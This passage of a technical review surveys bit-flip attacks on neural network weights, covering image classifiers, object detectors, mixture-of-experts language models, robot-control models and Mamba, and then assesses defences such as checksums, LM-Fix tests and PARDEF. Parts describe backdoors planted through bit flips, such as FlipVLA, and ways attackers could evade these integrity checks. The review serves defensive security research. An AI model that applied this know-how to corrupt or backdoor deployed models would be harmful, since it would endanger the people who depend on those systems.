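After one flip, the kernel responds more strongly to the even patch than to the edge. After a second, it detects edges again, but with the sign reversed. Another flip in the same kernel also undid some of the damage in MobileNetV3-Large. The first two flips removed 81% of the model's original accuracy. A third flip reduced that accuracy loss to 47% when it was in a kernel the attack had already hit, but raised it to 94% when it was in a different kernel.

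Galil and colleagues attacked 48 ImageNet classifiers with floating-point weights. Ten DNL flips removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 42 of them. The table gives the share of accuracy lost in some of the models.

| Model | DNL, 1 flip | DNL, 10 flips | One-pass, 1 flip | One-pass, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.2% | 88.5% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 5.4% | 61.1% | 24.0% | 99.9% |
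| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.7% | 28.4% | 3.3% | 60.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.7% | 61.5% | 39.6% | 99.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 23.0% | 95.8% | 17.6% | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.4% | 97.8% | 2.0% | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.0% | 22.2% | 30.8% | 99.7% |

The ConvNeXt models are more robust than AlexNet against DNL but less robust against the one-pass version. AlexNet's one-pass result of 50.8% is uncertain, however, because another table in the paper gives 93.2% for the same test. How robust a model appears also depends on the number of flips. EfficientNet-B4 had lost only 9.4% of its accuracy after nine DNL flips, so it would have seemed robust in a study that stopped there.

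Evidence that early layers are fragile is stronger within a single model than across architectures. In ShuffleNetV2, five flips in the first five layers removed 99.7% of the accuracy, while five in the last five layers removed 1.1%. This comparison holds the model and the attack fixed, although the weights in the early and late layers also differ in size. It doesn't explain why ConvNeXt-Base survives flips that ruin EfficientNet-B0, since those models differ in much more than their early filters.

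### Detectors and expert networks

Object detectors often use the same early filters as classifiers. Galil and colleagues attacked only this shared part, the backbone, and not the parts that draw boxes and outlines. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds objects, places them accurately and labels them correctly. One flip cut the box score of Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone from 0.38 to 0.01. YOLOv8-seg's score fell from 0.33 to 0.05.

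In one example, a damaged Mask R-CNN outlined a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label. The later parts of the detector could evidently still locate the animal even though the backbone's features no longer identified it correctly. Since the backbones come from image classification, these results mainly confirm the weakness of early filters and reveal less about detectors.

A mixture-of-experts language model can be broken by changing very few weights, even though each token passes through only a few of its expert networks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two sign flips in two different experts cut accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to zero. A likely reason is that attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, so damage to a few tokens in the prompt can affect the whole answer.

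Galil and colleagues support this with an exponent flip in one expert. The model's answer was gibberish from its first tokens, although those tokens had not passed through the damaged expert, which handled only 4.14% of tokens. The flip produced an infinite or undefined weight, which can corrupt every calculation that uses it, so the example is weak evidence of how milder damage spreads.

The two ordinary language models in the study needed more DNL flips, 14 in Qwen3-4B and 32 in an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model. But the three models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't establish that the mixture-of-experts design caused the difference. The early-layer rule also didn't hold in Qwen3-4B, where 30 flips confined to the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it.

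Mixture-of-experts models also have a router, absent from ordinary models, that chooses the experts for each token. In the Groundhog attack, Lin and colleagues flip bits in the router layers to keep a model generating text. Comparing only the experts with ordinary layers would miss this weakness.

### How a robot model produces its actions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Gao and colleagues compared models that produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA picks each movement from a list of 256 values, and OpenVLA-OFT calculates it directly. π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps.

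The table shows results on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks, with INT8 weights.

| Model | Task group | Success before | Chosen flips | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 88% | 3 | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 80% | 5 | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| π0 | Spatial | 70% | about 100 | 0% |
| π0 | Object | 86.7% | 100 | 3.3% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 93.3% | 300 | 0% |

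A single flip was also enough for OpenVLA-OFT. But the range of one to five flips for direct models applies only to these tasks. On a task in another simulator, an OpenVLA model still succeeded 12.5% of the time after three flips, and its success rate reached zero only after ten.

The proposed reason for the gap is that the flow weakens errors. A flow that pulls different starting points towards the same movement should also shrink the effect of a damaged weight. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for this. If the flow shrinks small differences at a rate of at least $\mu$, a fault's effect is at most

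$$C(\mu) = \frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

times the limit without any shrinking. To test the idea, they slightly changed the starting noise and measured how much of the change survived to the end. Between 16% and 38% survived in π0, and between 4% and 22% in π0.5.

The flows do shrink differences, but probably not by enough to account for the flow models needing at least 20 times as many flips as the direct ones. The paper warns against reading the percentages as a shrinking rate. Even if they are read that way, with $e^{-\mu}$ set equal to the surviving share, the formula gives a reduction by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4.

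Another measurement in the paper counts against this explanation. Three chosen flips shifted OpenVLA's movements by 62% of their typical size and π0's by 57%, so the immediate damage was similar. Yet those three flips stopped OpenVLA from completing any task, while π0 kept about half its usual success rate after 30 flips. The difference may therefore lie in how well each robot recovers from bad movements, or in some other feature of the models.

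Gao and colleagues also varied the number of refinement steps from 2 to 20. With more steps, one attack shifted the movements about half as far, but a stronger attack caused failure at every setting. They acknowledge that this test is inconclusive, because adding steps makes the calculation finer without changing the flow the model has learned.

The number of flips needed depends heavily on the attack. An attack designed to enlarge π0's movements in any direction needed about 1,000 flips, while one designed to push them all in one fixed direction needed about 100. The fixed-direction attack may need fewer because its effects at successive steps add up instead of partly cancelling, but the evidence for this is slight. On a scale where 1 means that every step pushes the same way, the fixed-direction attack averaged 1.000 and the other averaged 0.969.

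A physical robot arm running a version of π0.5 completed 14 of 20 trials before the attack, 16 of 20 with 100 random bit flips, and none with 100 chosen flips. The researchers made the flips in software. Of the chosen flips, 99 were in the layer that outputs the movement and 96 hit sign bits, whereas the random flips were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions. The trials show that chosen flips can make a physical robot fail at its task, but the comparison with random flips doesn't show how much the failure depended on choosing particular weights within that layer.

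The gap between direct and flow models didn't appear in a backdoor attack. *FlipVLA* used 68 flips in both OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, which uses flow matching. Across four groups of tasks, the attack success rate was 90% to 99% in OpenVLA-OFT and 93% to 100% in GR00T N1.7. The flips were in layers that feed the action-producing part of each model, so the flow received corrupted information from the start. However, the budget was fixed at 68 flips, and either model might have needed fewer.

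### Attention and convolution

Vision transformers gained a reputation for resisting bit flips. Zhou, Kundu and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?* that the flips in their experiments were concentrated in the classification layer and the feed-forward layers, especially in the first and last few blocks. Few flips were in the attention layers, which could mean that attention is robust or only that the search found easier targets elsewhere.

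Galil and colleagues' comparison shows that vision transformers' reputation for resisting bit flips holds for some attacks but not others. After five flips, progressive bit search had removed 99.7% of ResNet-50's accuracy but 30.1% of that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. ZeBRA, a search that generates its own test images, removed 45.8% of ViT-B/16's accuracy after ten flips. In the study's full results, however, one DNL flip removed 97.2%. The smallest vision transformer tested, ViT-Tiny, lost 99.7% from one flip.

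Attackers can also target the few numbers that compressed vision transformers keep in wider formats. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* (Wang, 2025) describes an attack on scale factors, which convert stored integers back into weights. One scale factor applies to many weights, so a single bit flip changes all of them. With 50 flips, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on five vision transformer architectures. It needed between an eighth and a twentieth as many flips as the best earlier attack.

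ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 also differ in their activation functions, normalisation and training, so comparing them doesn't prove that attention makes a model more fragile than convolution does. A fair test would train two networks the same way, with only the attention layers replaced in one of them.

### State-space models

A state-space model such as Mamba processes text without attention. It keeps a running summary, the state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form,

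$$h_{t+1} = (1 + \delta A)\,h_t + \delta B\,x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state, $x_t$ the new input and $\delta$ a step size. $A$ controls how much of the old state survives, and $B$ how much of the input enters.

In *COBRA*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), who also developed AttentionBreaker, searched Mamba models for damaging bits. Flipping one bit in Mamba-1.4B raised perplexity from 18.9 to 3.75 million and cut accuracy at predicting a passage's last word from 74.6% to zero.

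The flipped bit was in the stored numbers that determine $A$. Mamba stores these as logarithms and takes their exponential, which magnifies any error. For instance, if a flip changes a stored 2 to an 8, the result grows by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. The model also applies $A$ at every token.

Damage in these layers increased from the first block to the last, so the search chose the last block. An attacker restricted to the last two blocks could still cut accuracy on school science questions from 62.5% to 15.2% with one flip. The rule that early layers matter most therefore does not hold for Mamba-1.4B.

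Other state-space designs had different weak points. In Mamba2, a later version, the layers that carry information into and out of each block were among the most sensitive parts. Attacking the three Mamba2 models took 4, 5 and 9 flips, although the paper's text gives 32 for the last. Attacking Hymba, which combines attention with a state-space model, took two. For MambaVision, an image classifier that also combines them, it took 22 to 24 flips to remove nearly half the accuracy.

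These results show that state-space models can be as fragile as transformers, several of which *SBFA* had already ruined with single bit flips. The results can't show that either architecture is more fragile, because *COBRA* did not attack a transformer of similar size, training and number format.

Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, studied random flips in one part at a time of MedMamba, a medical image classifier. On tissue images, average accuracy was 89.7% without flips. Four flips lowered it to 52.2% in the patch embedding (which turns the image into the model's first features), 56.2% in the state-space parts and 70.1% in the final classifier.

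Early and state-space parts are reportedly the most sensitive to bit flips. But the parts contain different numbers of weights, so four flips damage a larger share of a small part than of a large one. Flipping the same proportion of bits in each part would separate the effect of size from that of function.

### Number format

Number format is easier to isolate than architecture because researchers can convert one trained model into several formats. When Gao and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT in BF16, flipping the top exponent bit of one large weight shifted the model's movements by 38% of their typical size. Ten or more random flips produced undefined values. In INT8, 300 random flips shifted the movements by less than 1%. Integer storage protects well against random flips, as long as the scale factors stay intact.

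Quantizing weights protects much less against chosen bit flips than against random ones, as Rakin and colleagues showed with progressive bit search. Using still fewer bits doesn't reliably help. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) reports an attack that reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to below 10% with 8-, 6- and 4-bit weights, even when the attacker had recovered only 80% of the model's information.

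The *COBRA* results include compressed versions of the same Mamba models.

| Model and weight format | Flips | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B, FP16 | 1 | 18.9 | 3.75 million |
| Mamba-1.4B, 8-bit | 4 | 22.2 | 50 |
| Mamba-1.4B, 4-bit | 1 | 23.6 | 607 |
| Mamba-2.8B, FP16 | 1 | 16.3 | 123,000 |
| Mamba-2.8B, 8-bit | 1 | 19.5 | 12.6 billion |
| Mamba-2.8B, 4-bit | 1 | 9.9 | 765,000 |

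The 8-bit format gave some protection to the smaller model but none to the larger one. Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of weight format, because the 8-bit versions also store activations in 8 bits, while the 4-bit versions keep them in 16 bits.

The extreme case is a binary network, in which every weight is either +1 or −1 before scaling. A bit flip can only reverse a weight's sign, so it cannot make one weight much larger than its neighbours. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which binary weights greatly improved resistance to progressive bit search but lowered ordinary accuracy.

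DNL gave a different result. The table shows the share of accuracy it removed from two versions of ResNet-18.

| Weight format | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 10.3% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 41.9% | 70.6% |
| Binary | 0.1% | 12.9% | 60.7% | 90.4% | 96.5% |

The binary network did better against one or two flips and worse against three or more. Galil and colleagues' conclusion that binary weights alone offer negligible protection is too strong for an attacker limited to one flip. Their attack also flips only sign bits, so it omits the exponent flips to which floating-point models are most vulnerable.

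### Size and activation outliers

The claim that larger models are safer comes partly from Yan and colleagues, who found that a 70-billion-parameter model kept far more accuracy after 5,000 flips than one with 1.5 billion. Because both models received the same number of flips, the damage to the larger one was much sparser, at about one flip for every 14 million weights compared with one for every 300,000 in the smaller model.

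Galil and colleagues found no clear link between size and damage in five families of image classifiers. ResNet-152 lost 32% of its accuracy after ten DNL flips, while the much smaller ResNet-18 lost 71%. But the large ConvNeXt model lost more than the base model. In *COBRA*, the smallest Mamba model needed four flips and the two larger ones needed one each, but among the Mamba2 models the number rose with size. Other differences between models easily outweigh any effect of size on targeted attacks.

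Another proposed explanation is that language models have activation outliers, a few activations far larger than the rest, which magnify any change to the weights that multiply them. This only partly explains super weights, because restoring the large activation in Llama-7B left most of the damage in place. Outliers probably explain some collapses, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the general cause.

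A better test would remove the outliers without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating the activations by a matrix $Q$ and the weights to match does this, because

$$Wz = (WQ^{\top})(Qz)$$

for any rotation. Spreading one activation of 300 evenly over 4,096 positions leaves about 4.7 in each, so the same change to one weight does much less. *Rotated Robustness* uses rotation as a defence. Even so, a successful defence would not prove that outliers were the cause, because rotation also mixes the weights and can remove unusually large ones.

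### Why rankings reverse

Each attack gives only an upper limit on the number of flips needed to ruin a model. Suppose an attack uses 3 flips to ruin model A and 100 to ruin model B. The true minimum could still be 1 for both. Showing that B is safer would require proof that no set of 3 or fewer flips can ruin it.

Published results contain several reversals. The table gives the share of accuracy lost in pairs of models from Galil and colleagues' study.

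| Attack | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| One DNL flip | ViT-B/16: 97.2% | ResNet-50: 6.7% |
| One one-pass flip | ViT-B/16: 17.2% | ResNet-50: 99.4% |
| Ten sign flips | EfficientNet-B0: 95.8% | ResNet-18: 70.6% |
| Ten top-exponent flips | EfficientNet-B0: 37.4% | ResNet-18: 99.9% |

Only the method of choosing the weight changed in the first pair, while the attacker flipped a different kind of bit in the second. Selecting weights by size may explain part of the difference in the second pair's results, because flipping the top exponent bit shrinks a weight of 2 or more instead of enlarging it. An attacker who chose smaller weights for exponent flips might do more damage to EfficientNet-B0.

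Results for language models also depend on the attack. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to single bit flips varied with both the model and the method used to select the bit. They also found that some methods that use data did more damage than the data-free ones they tested. A ranking of models is more credible when it uses the most damaging result from several attacks on each model, but a new attack can still overturn it.

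The most useful ranking also depends on how much control the attacker has. Someone who can flip any chosen bit needs only the weakest one. A Rowhammer attacker may have to accept whichever bits the memory allows, so the share of harmful bits matters more than the smallest number of flips. Qwen3-30B-A3B looks extremely fragile by the smallest number of flips but fairly sturdy by the share of harmful bits. Two chosen sign flips reduced its accuracy from 78% to zero, but it still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips in its first five blocks.

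## Defences and how far they hold

Some defences detect a changed weight. Others limit the damage it can do, guard the weights that matter most, or repair and conceal the weights. Most work well against the attacks their inventors tried. Attackers who know about a defence and plan around it are harder to stop, and several defences have never been tested against them.

### Checking the file and the copy in memory

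The basic check on a model file is to compare its cryptographic hash with the one the owner recorded when approving the model. A supplier can also sign the hash with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm where the file came from.

Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) list some limits of this check in *WIP*. If a third party has retrained a public model's last layer, the owner has no earlier hash to compare with the new file. An attacker can time a change to coincide with a legitimate update. A failed comparison doesn't show what the attacker was trying to do.

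A check at loading also misses later changes to the copy in memory, and a model may run from that copy for weeks. The owner can hash the copy repeatedly, but each check has to read every weight, and the model keeps using any altered weights until the next check.

*RADAR* narrows this gap by checking INT8 weights each time the processor fetches them. It divides a layer's weights into groups, adds up the stored integers in each group to get a sum $M$, and keeps a two-bit signature:

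$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

Flipping one sign bit changes the sum by 128, which always changes $S_B$. Flipping two in the same direction changes it by 256, which always changes $S_A$. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the program uses a secret key to choose which weights to negate before adding. In this example, it negates the second weight.

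| Stored weights | Plain sum | Signature | Sum with the key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, −10, 40, 5 | 60 | 00 | 80 | 00 |
| −103, −10, 40, 5 (one flip) | −68 | 11 | −48 | 11 |
| −103, 118, 40, 5 (two opposite flips) | 60 | 00 | −176 | 10 |

The keyed sum detects the two opposite flips that the plain sum misses. An attacker without the key can't tell which pairs of flips will cancel. The scheme also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, so the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

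When a signature doesn't match, the program sets the whole group to zero. This crude repair works because most weights are small, while a flip usually makes one of them large. Ten chosen flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing the flagged groups brought it back up to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512. With the larger groups, the signatures took 5.6 KB and added 1.8% to the simulated running time. A standard checksum would have taken 36.4 KB and added about 10%.

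The signature is weaker against flips of lower bits. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes $S_B$ only about half the time, but an attacker who avoided sign bits needed about 30 flips in ResNet-20 instead of 10. The scheme also covers only the integer weights, so it would miss flips in the few wider-format numbers that Abumandour and colleagues targeted. A check on weights also cannot detect changes to the program that uses them. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack of this kind on compiled models that needed 1.4 flips on average.

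### Testing a language model with a fixed input

The owner can also detect a change by running the model on an input whose correct output is already recorded. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. After each reply, and before the user sees it, the system feeds the model a fixed test text, generates one token and compares the numbers in a late layer with the stored ones. Any difference means something has changed.

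The researchers flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. A longer test text caught more of the flips but took more time.

| Model | Flips caught, 1 token | Flips caught, 200 tokens | Added time, 200 tokens | Flips caught, 1,000 tokens | Added time, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, FP8 | 8.1% | 97.1% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, INT8 | 34.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
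| Qwen2-7B, BF16 | 14.2% | 91.4% | 3.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a detection rate above 94% for single flips, but with 200 tokens the rate fell short of that for five of the ten models. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, so the misses matter less than their number suggests. The added time is measured relative to generating replies of up to 200 tokens, so the same test would add proportionally more time for a service that gives very short replies.

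LM-Fix can also repair the damage without reloading the model. It finds the rows and columns whose outputs have changed, then recovers the original weights from stored results. For example, if the owner has recorded that 3 × 2 + 4 × $w$ = 26, the lost weight $w$ must be 5. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, using extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model. Repair was more than 100 times faster than a full reload.

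A fixed test can only reveal changes that affect the model's output on the test inputs. In the mail filter, a test message from an unknown sender would never expose a change to a known-sender weight. A backdoor that responds only to its trigger might escape detection in the same way. Tahmasivand and colleagues caught every attempt by two published attacks that used 5 to 25 bit flips, but neither attack was designed to evade the test. Evans and Tanner's formula shows how to change a layer while preserving the scores on chosen inputs, so an owner should keep the test text secret. An attacker limited to bit flips would still find it difficult to preserve those scores exactly.

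### Detecting Weight Surgery

Weight Surgery edits only the final layer of a face recognition system, so the earlier layers still distinguish people correctly. To detect the attack, Khan and colleagues estimate the probability that two photographs show different people, first from the last non-linear layer and then from the final layer. If the estimates are 0.98 and 0.03, the gap of 0.95 suggests that someone has merged two identities. The owner can calibrate the detector with just 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, and does not need a clean copy of the model.

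The researchers attacked FaceNet 1,000 times by merging the identities of two people and another 1,000 times by splitting the identities of four. When set to flag one ordinary pair in a thousand by mistake, the detector caught 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of split pairs. At one false alarm in ten thousand, it caught 92.5% of merged pairs. An airport making 100,000 ordinary comparisons a day would get about 100 false alarms at the first setting and 10 at the second.

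The detector works less well for people who look alike, because the earlier layer identifies them with less confidence. It also fails if the attacker changes the earlier layers, though this case was not tested. An owner who knows which public model the supplier started from can partly guard against such changes by comparing hashes of the earlier layers with those of the original.

### Limiting what a flip can do

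Clipping forces every weight back into its layer's original range before the model uses it. This stops an exponent flip from producing a value of 10³⁸, but doesn't change a flipped weight that stays within the range. The single-bit attack in *SBFA* only makes flips that stay within the range, so clipping wouldn't alter any of them. *BitHydra* tested clipping against its own attack, which still pushed at least 98% of replies to the length limit on Qwen1.5 and Llama-3. Retraining to move the critical bits worked somewhat better, but replies still averaged more than 1,775 tokens.

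Another proposal multiplies every stored weight by a constant $c$ and divides by $c$ during the calculation, which shrinks any fixed-size error. This doesn't protect against a sign flip, because the size of that error scales with the stored weight. As Galil and colleagues point out, the flip turns $c\theta$ into $-c\theta$, and dividing by $c$ gives $-\theta$, the same result as without the defence.

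Binary weights limit an attacker to sign flips. How well this works as a defence depends on the attack. In *DNN-Defender* (2023), it took more than 1,000 flips to bring the accuracy of a network with binary weights and activations close to chance. But the targeted attack in *T-BFA* (2020) succeeded more than 97% of the time against a binary network. It needed tens of flips or fewer, about five times as many as without the defence. The sign-flip attack of Galil and colleagues badly damaged a binary ResNet-18 with three flips.

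*Aegis* (2023) adds small classifiers at several depths, so the network can classify some inputs before they reach the final layer. An attacker who alters only the final layer doesn't affect those inputs, and has to flip more bits to affect every exit.

Binary weights and Aegis both require retraining and can reduce accuracy considerably. Duan and colleagues measured the loss, in percentage points, for several networks. The table also includes RA-BNN, a binary design meant to preserve accuracy.

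| Images and network | Accuracy before | Binary weights | RA-BNN | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.9% | −10.2 | −7.7 | −17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.6% | −7.4 | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 67.0% | −15.0 | −10.7 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.4% | −24.7 | −7.1 | −11.4 |

The first Aegis figure is far worse than the loss reported in the original Aegis paper, perhaps partly because the two teams trained the network differently. Even so, few owners would accept losses like these to guard against an attack they may never face.

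### Guarding the most sensitive weights

If a few weights matter far more than the rest, an owner could protect only those, for example by storing several copies of their sign bits and taking a majority vote. Galil and colleagues tested this against progressive bit search. The table shows the share of accuracy lost, averaged over attacks of one to ten flips.

| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
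|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

Protecting 1% of the weights almost stopped the attack on three of the models. The paper's text says it did so on every model tried, but MobileNet-V2 still lost nearly half its accuracy. Which weights are protected matters more than how many. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped, while protecting a small share of the largest weights helped a great deal.

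If the most sensitive weights are protected, an attacker can target the next most sensitive ones. Gao and colleagues tested this on robot-control models by barring the attacker from the protected weights and running the search again on the rest. In OpenVLA-OFT, protecting the layer that outputs the movements did not help, because the attack moved to an early layer and still needed only three flips to disrupt the movements badly. Protecting that early layer as well, for a total of 5.3% of the weights, raised the number of flips needed to 100. Extending protection to six early layers (20.6% of the weights) gave no further gain.

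In simulated tasks, an OpenVLA model succeeded 90% of the time before any attack and 0% of the time after three chosen bit flips. With one early layer protected (3.1% of the weights), it succeeded 80% of the time after three flips and 60% after 100, by which point the attack's search for bits to flip had moved to later layers. With a random slice of similar size protected instead, it succeeded 10% of the time after three flips.

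Selective protection failed on the flow-matching model π0, where the attack spread to other weights even when 14% of the part that produces the movements was protected. It therefore works only where the sensitive weights are few and the next most sensitive ones are much less useful to the attacker. The Llama model in which *SBFA* found critical bits outside the most vulnerable matrix doesn't meet that condition.

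### Repairing and concealing the weights

PARDEF, which Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, combines three measures to protect a model without retraining it. It aims to resist bit flips, small changes to many weights and coordinated changes to whole channels.

The defence has three parts. First, it uses a secret key to shuffle each layer's channels and, where the activation function allows, rescale them. It then adjusts neighbouring layers so that the network's outputs stay the same. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Second, it stores the weights as eight-bit integers with an error-correcting code that uses one stored bit in eight as a check bit. When the program loads the file, it corrects small errors and is supposed to refuse a file with larger ones. Third, it adds slight random noise to the weights each time the model runs and averages the scores from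 five noisy copies. If the two leading classes have close scores, it runs 25 copies and takes a majority vote.

Secretly shuffling the channels can hinder a particular search, but it protects the model less than the number of possible orders suggests. An attacker with the deployed file can search the shuffled model directly, and because that model computes the same function as the original, the attacker needs to alter no more channels than before to ruin it.

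Duan and colleagues gave the attacker the transformed model and full knowledge of the method, but not the keys. The table shows attack success rates across six combinations of network and image set. The last column is for an attacker who targeted several of the measures at once.

| Attack | No defence | PARDEF | PARDEF, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 50 bit flips | 71–85% | 34–41% | 42–50% |
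| Structured: 5 channels | 80–93% | 40–61% | 49–70% |
| Continuous: every weight by a small amount | 20–59% | 5–19% | 10–24% |

PARDEF usually helps, but a combined attack on channels still succeeds about half the time or more. In the worst case, on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, the combined continuous attack succeeded on 24.4% of images, compared with 25.7% for the attack on the unprotected network.

The figures for bit flips also seem to leave out part of the defence. In a separate test with 50 flips, the code corrected 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks, flagged 29% to 36% as beyond repair, and got at most 0.6% wrong without flagging the error. A program that refused files with unrepairable blocks would have rejected nearly every attacked model, so the success rates must come from models that ran anyway. Refusing these files would prevent wrong answers but let an attacker shut the service down.

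The defence lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 points, and the typical response took up to 7% longer. If an attacker forced every input into the 25-copy vote, responses would take about 3.5 to 4 times as long. Files shrank by about 70% because eight-bit integers replaced 32-bit numbers.

PARDEF's strongest guarantees depend on a trusted hardware enclave, a protected area of the processor that hides the keys from the rest of the machine. Without secure storage for the keys, the shuffle no longer hides anything, though the code and the noisy averaging still work. PARDEF also excludes changes made after loading, so it defends stored files but offers little against Rowhammer. The attack succeeded on 44% to 49% of images with 75 flips in the file, and on 68% to 75% with the same number in memory.

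### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A fair test of a defence gives the attacker all information except secrets the defence can actually protect, such as a key inside an enclave. The attacker then runs a new search on the defended model, because the defence may block flips chosen for the undefended model only by changing which weights are vulnerable. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws so that the noise doesn't hide the best direction. Researchers should also raise the attack budget until the attack works, to measure how much the defence increases the budget needed.

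| Defence | Attacker in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RADAR* | Knew about the checksum but not the key, and added ten flips meant to cancel | Detection stayed at a similar level |
| *Aegis* | Attacked every exit | Held up in its inventors' tests, while an older design with several exits failed |
| *DNN-Defender*, which protects chosen bits inside the memory | Skipped the protected bits and flipped others | Could reduce the damage to that of random flips |
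| Selective protection by Gao and colleagues | Searched again among the unprotected weights | Helped OpenVLA models, failed on π0 |
| PARDEF | Knew everything except the keys | Usually reduced success, but often left it high |
| LM-Fix | Used published attacks that ignored the test | Evasion untested |
| Weight Surgery detector | Edited only the last layer | Evasion untested |

Most of these teams tested their defence with an attack they designed themselves, and they have little reason to find the strongest one. Independent attacks are more convincing tests. Galil and colleagues describe one on DeepNcode, a defence that stores each weight as a longer codeword and corrects small errors. An attacker without the codebook can flip stored bits and watch the decoded values to find a nearby valid codeword for a weight of the opposite sign, which the decoder accepts as correct.

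### Protecting one layer or the whole model

The saving from protecting only one layer depends on the kind of protection. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 GB to an INT8 model with seven billion parameters. At the same rate, protecting the 3.1% of weights in one early layer would take about 27 MB. That is a large saving on a small robot computer, but protecting only that layer leaves the other 97% of the weights open to attack.

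Detecting changes takes much less storage than correcting them. *RADAR* uses a two-bit signature for every 512 weights, which would take about 3.4 MB for the whole seven-billion-parameter model, less than the byte-based protection needs for a single layer. Nobody has shown that these signatures work as well on a model of that size, and the owner would still need a clean copy to restore damaged weights. But where storage is the main constraint, checking every layer and reloading after an alarm looks better than correcting errors in just one.

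Protecting a single layer makes more sense when the attacker can reach only that layer, or when the protection adds a lot of overhead per weight, as it does when the layer has to run inside an enclave. For attacks on memory, the owner can also turn on error-correcting memory, which covers every layer. GPUThor has shown that this defence can fail.
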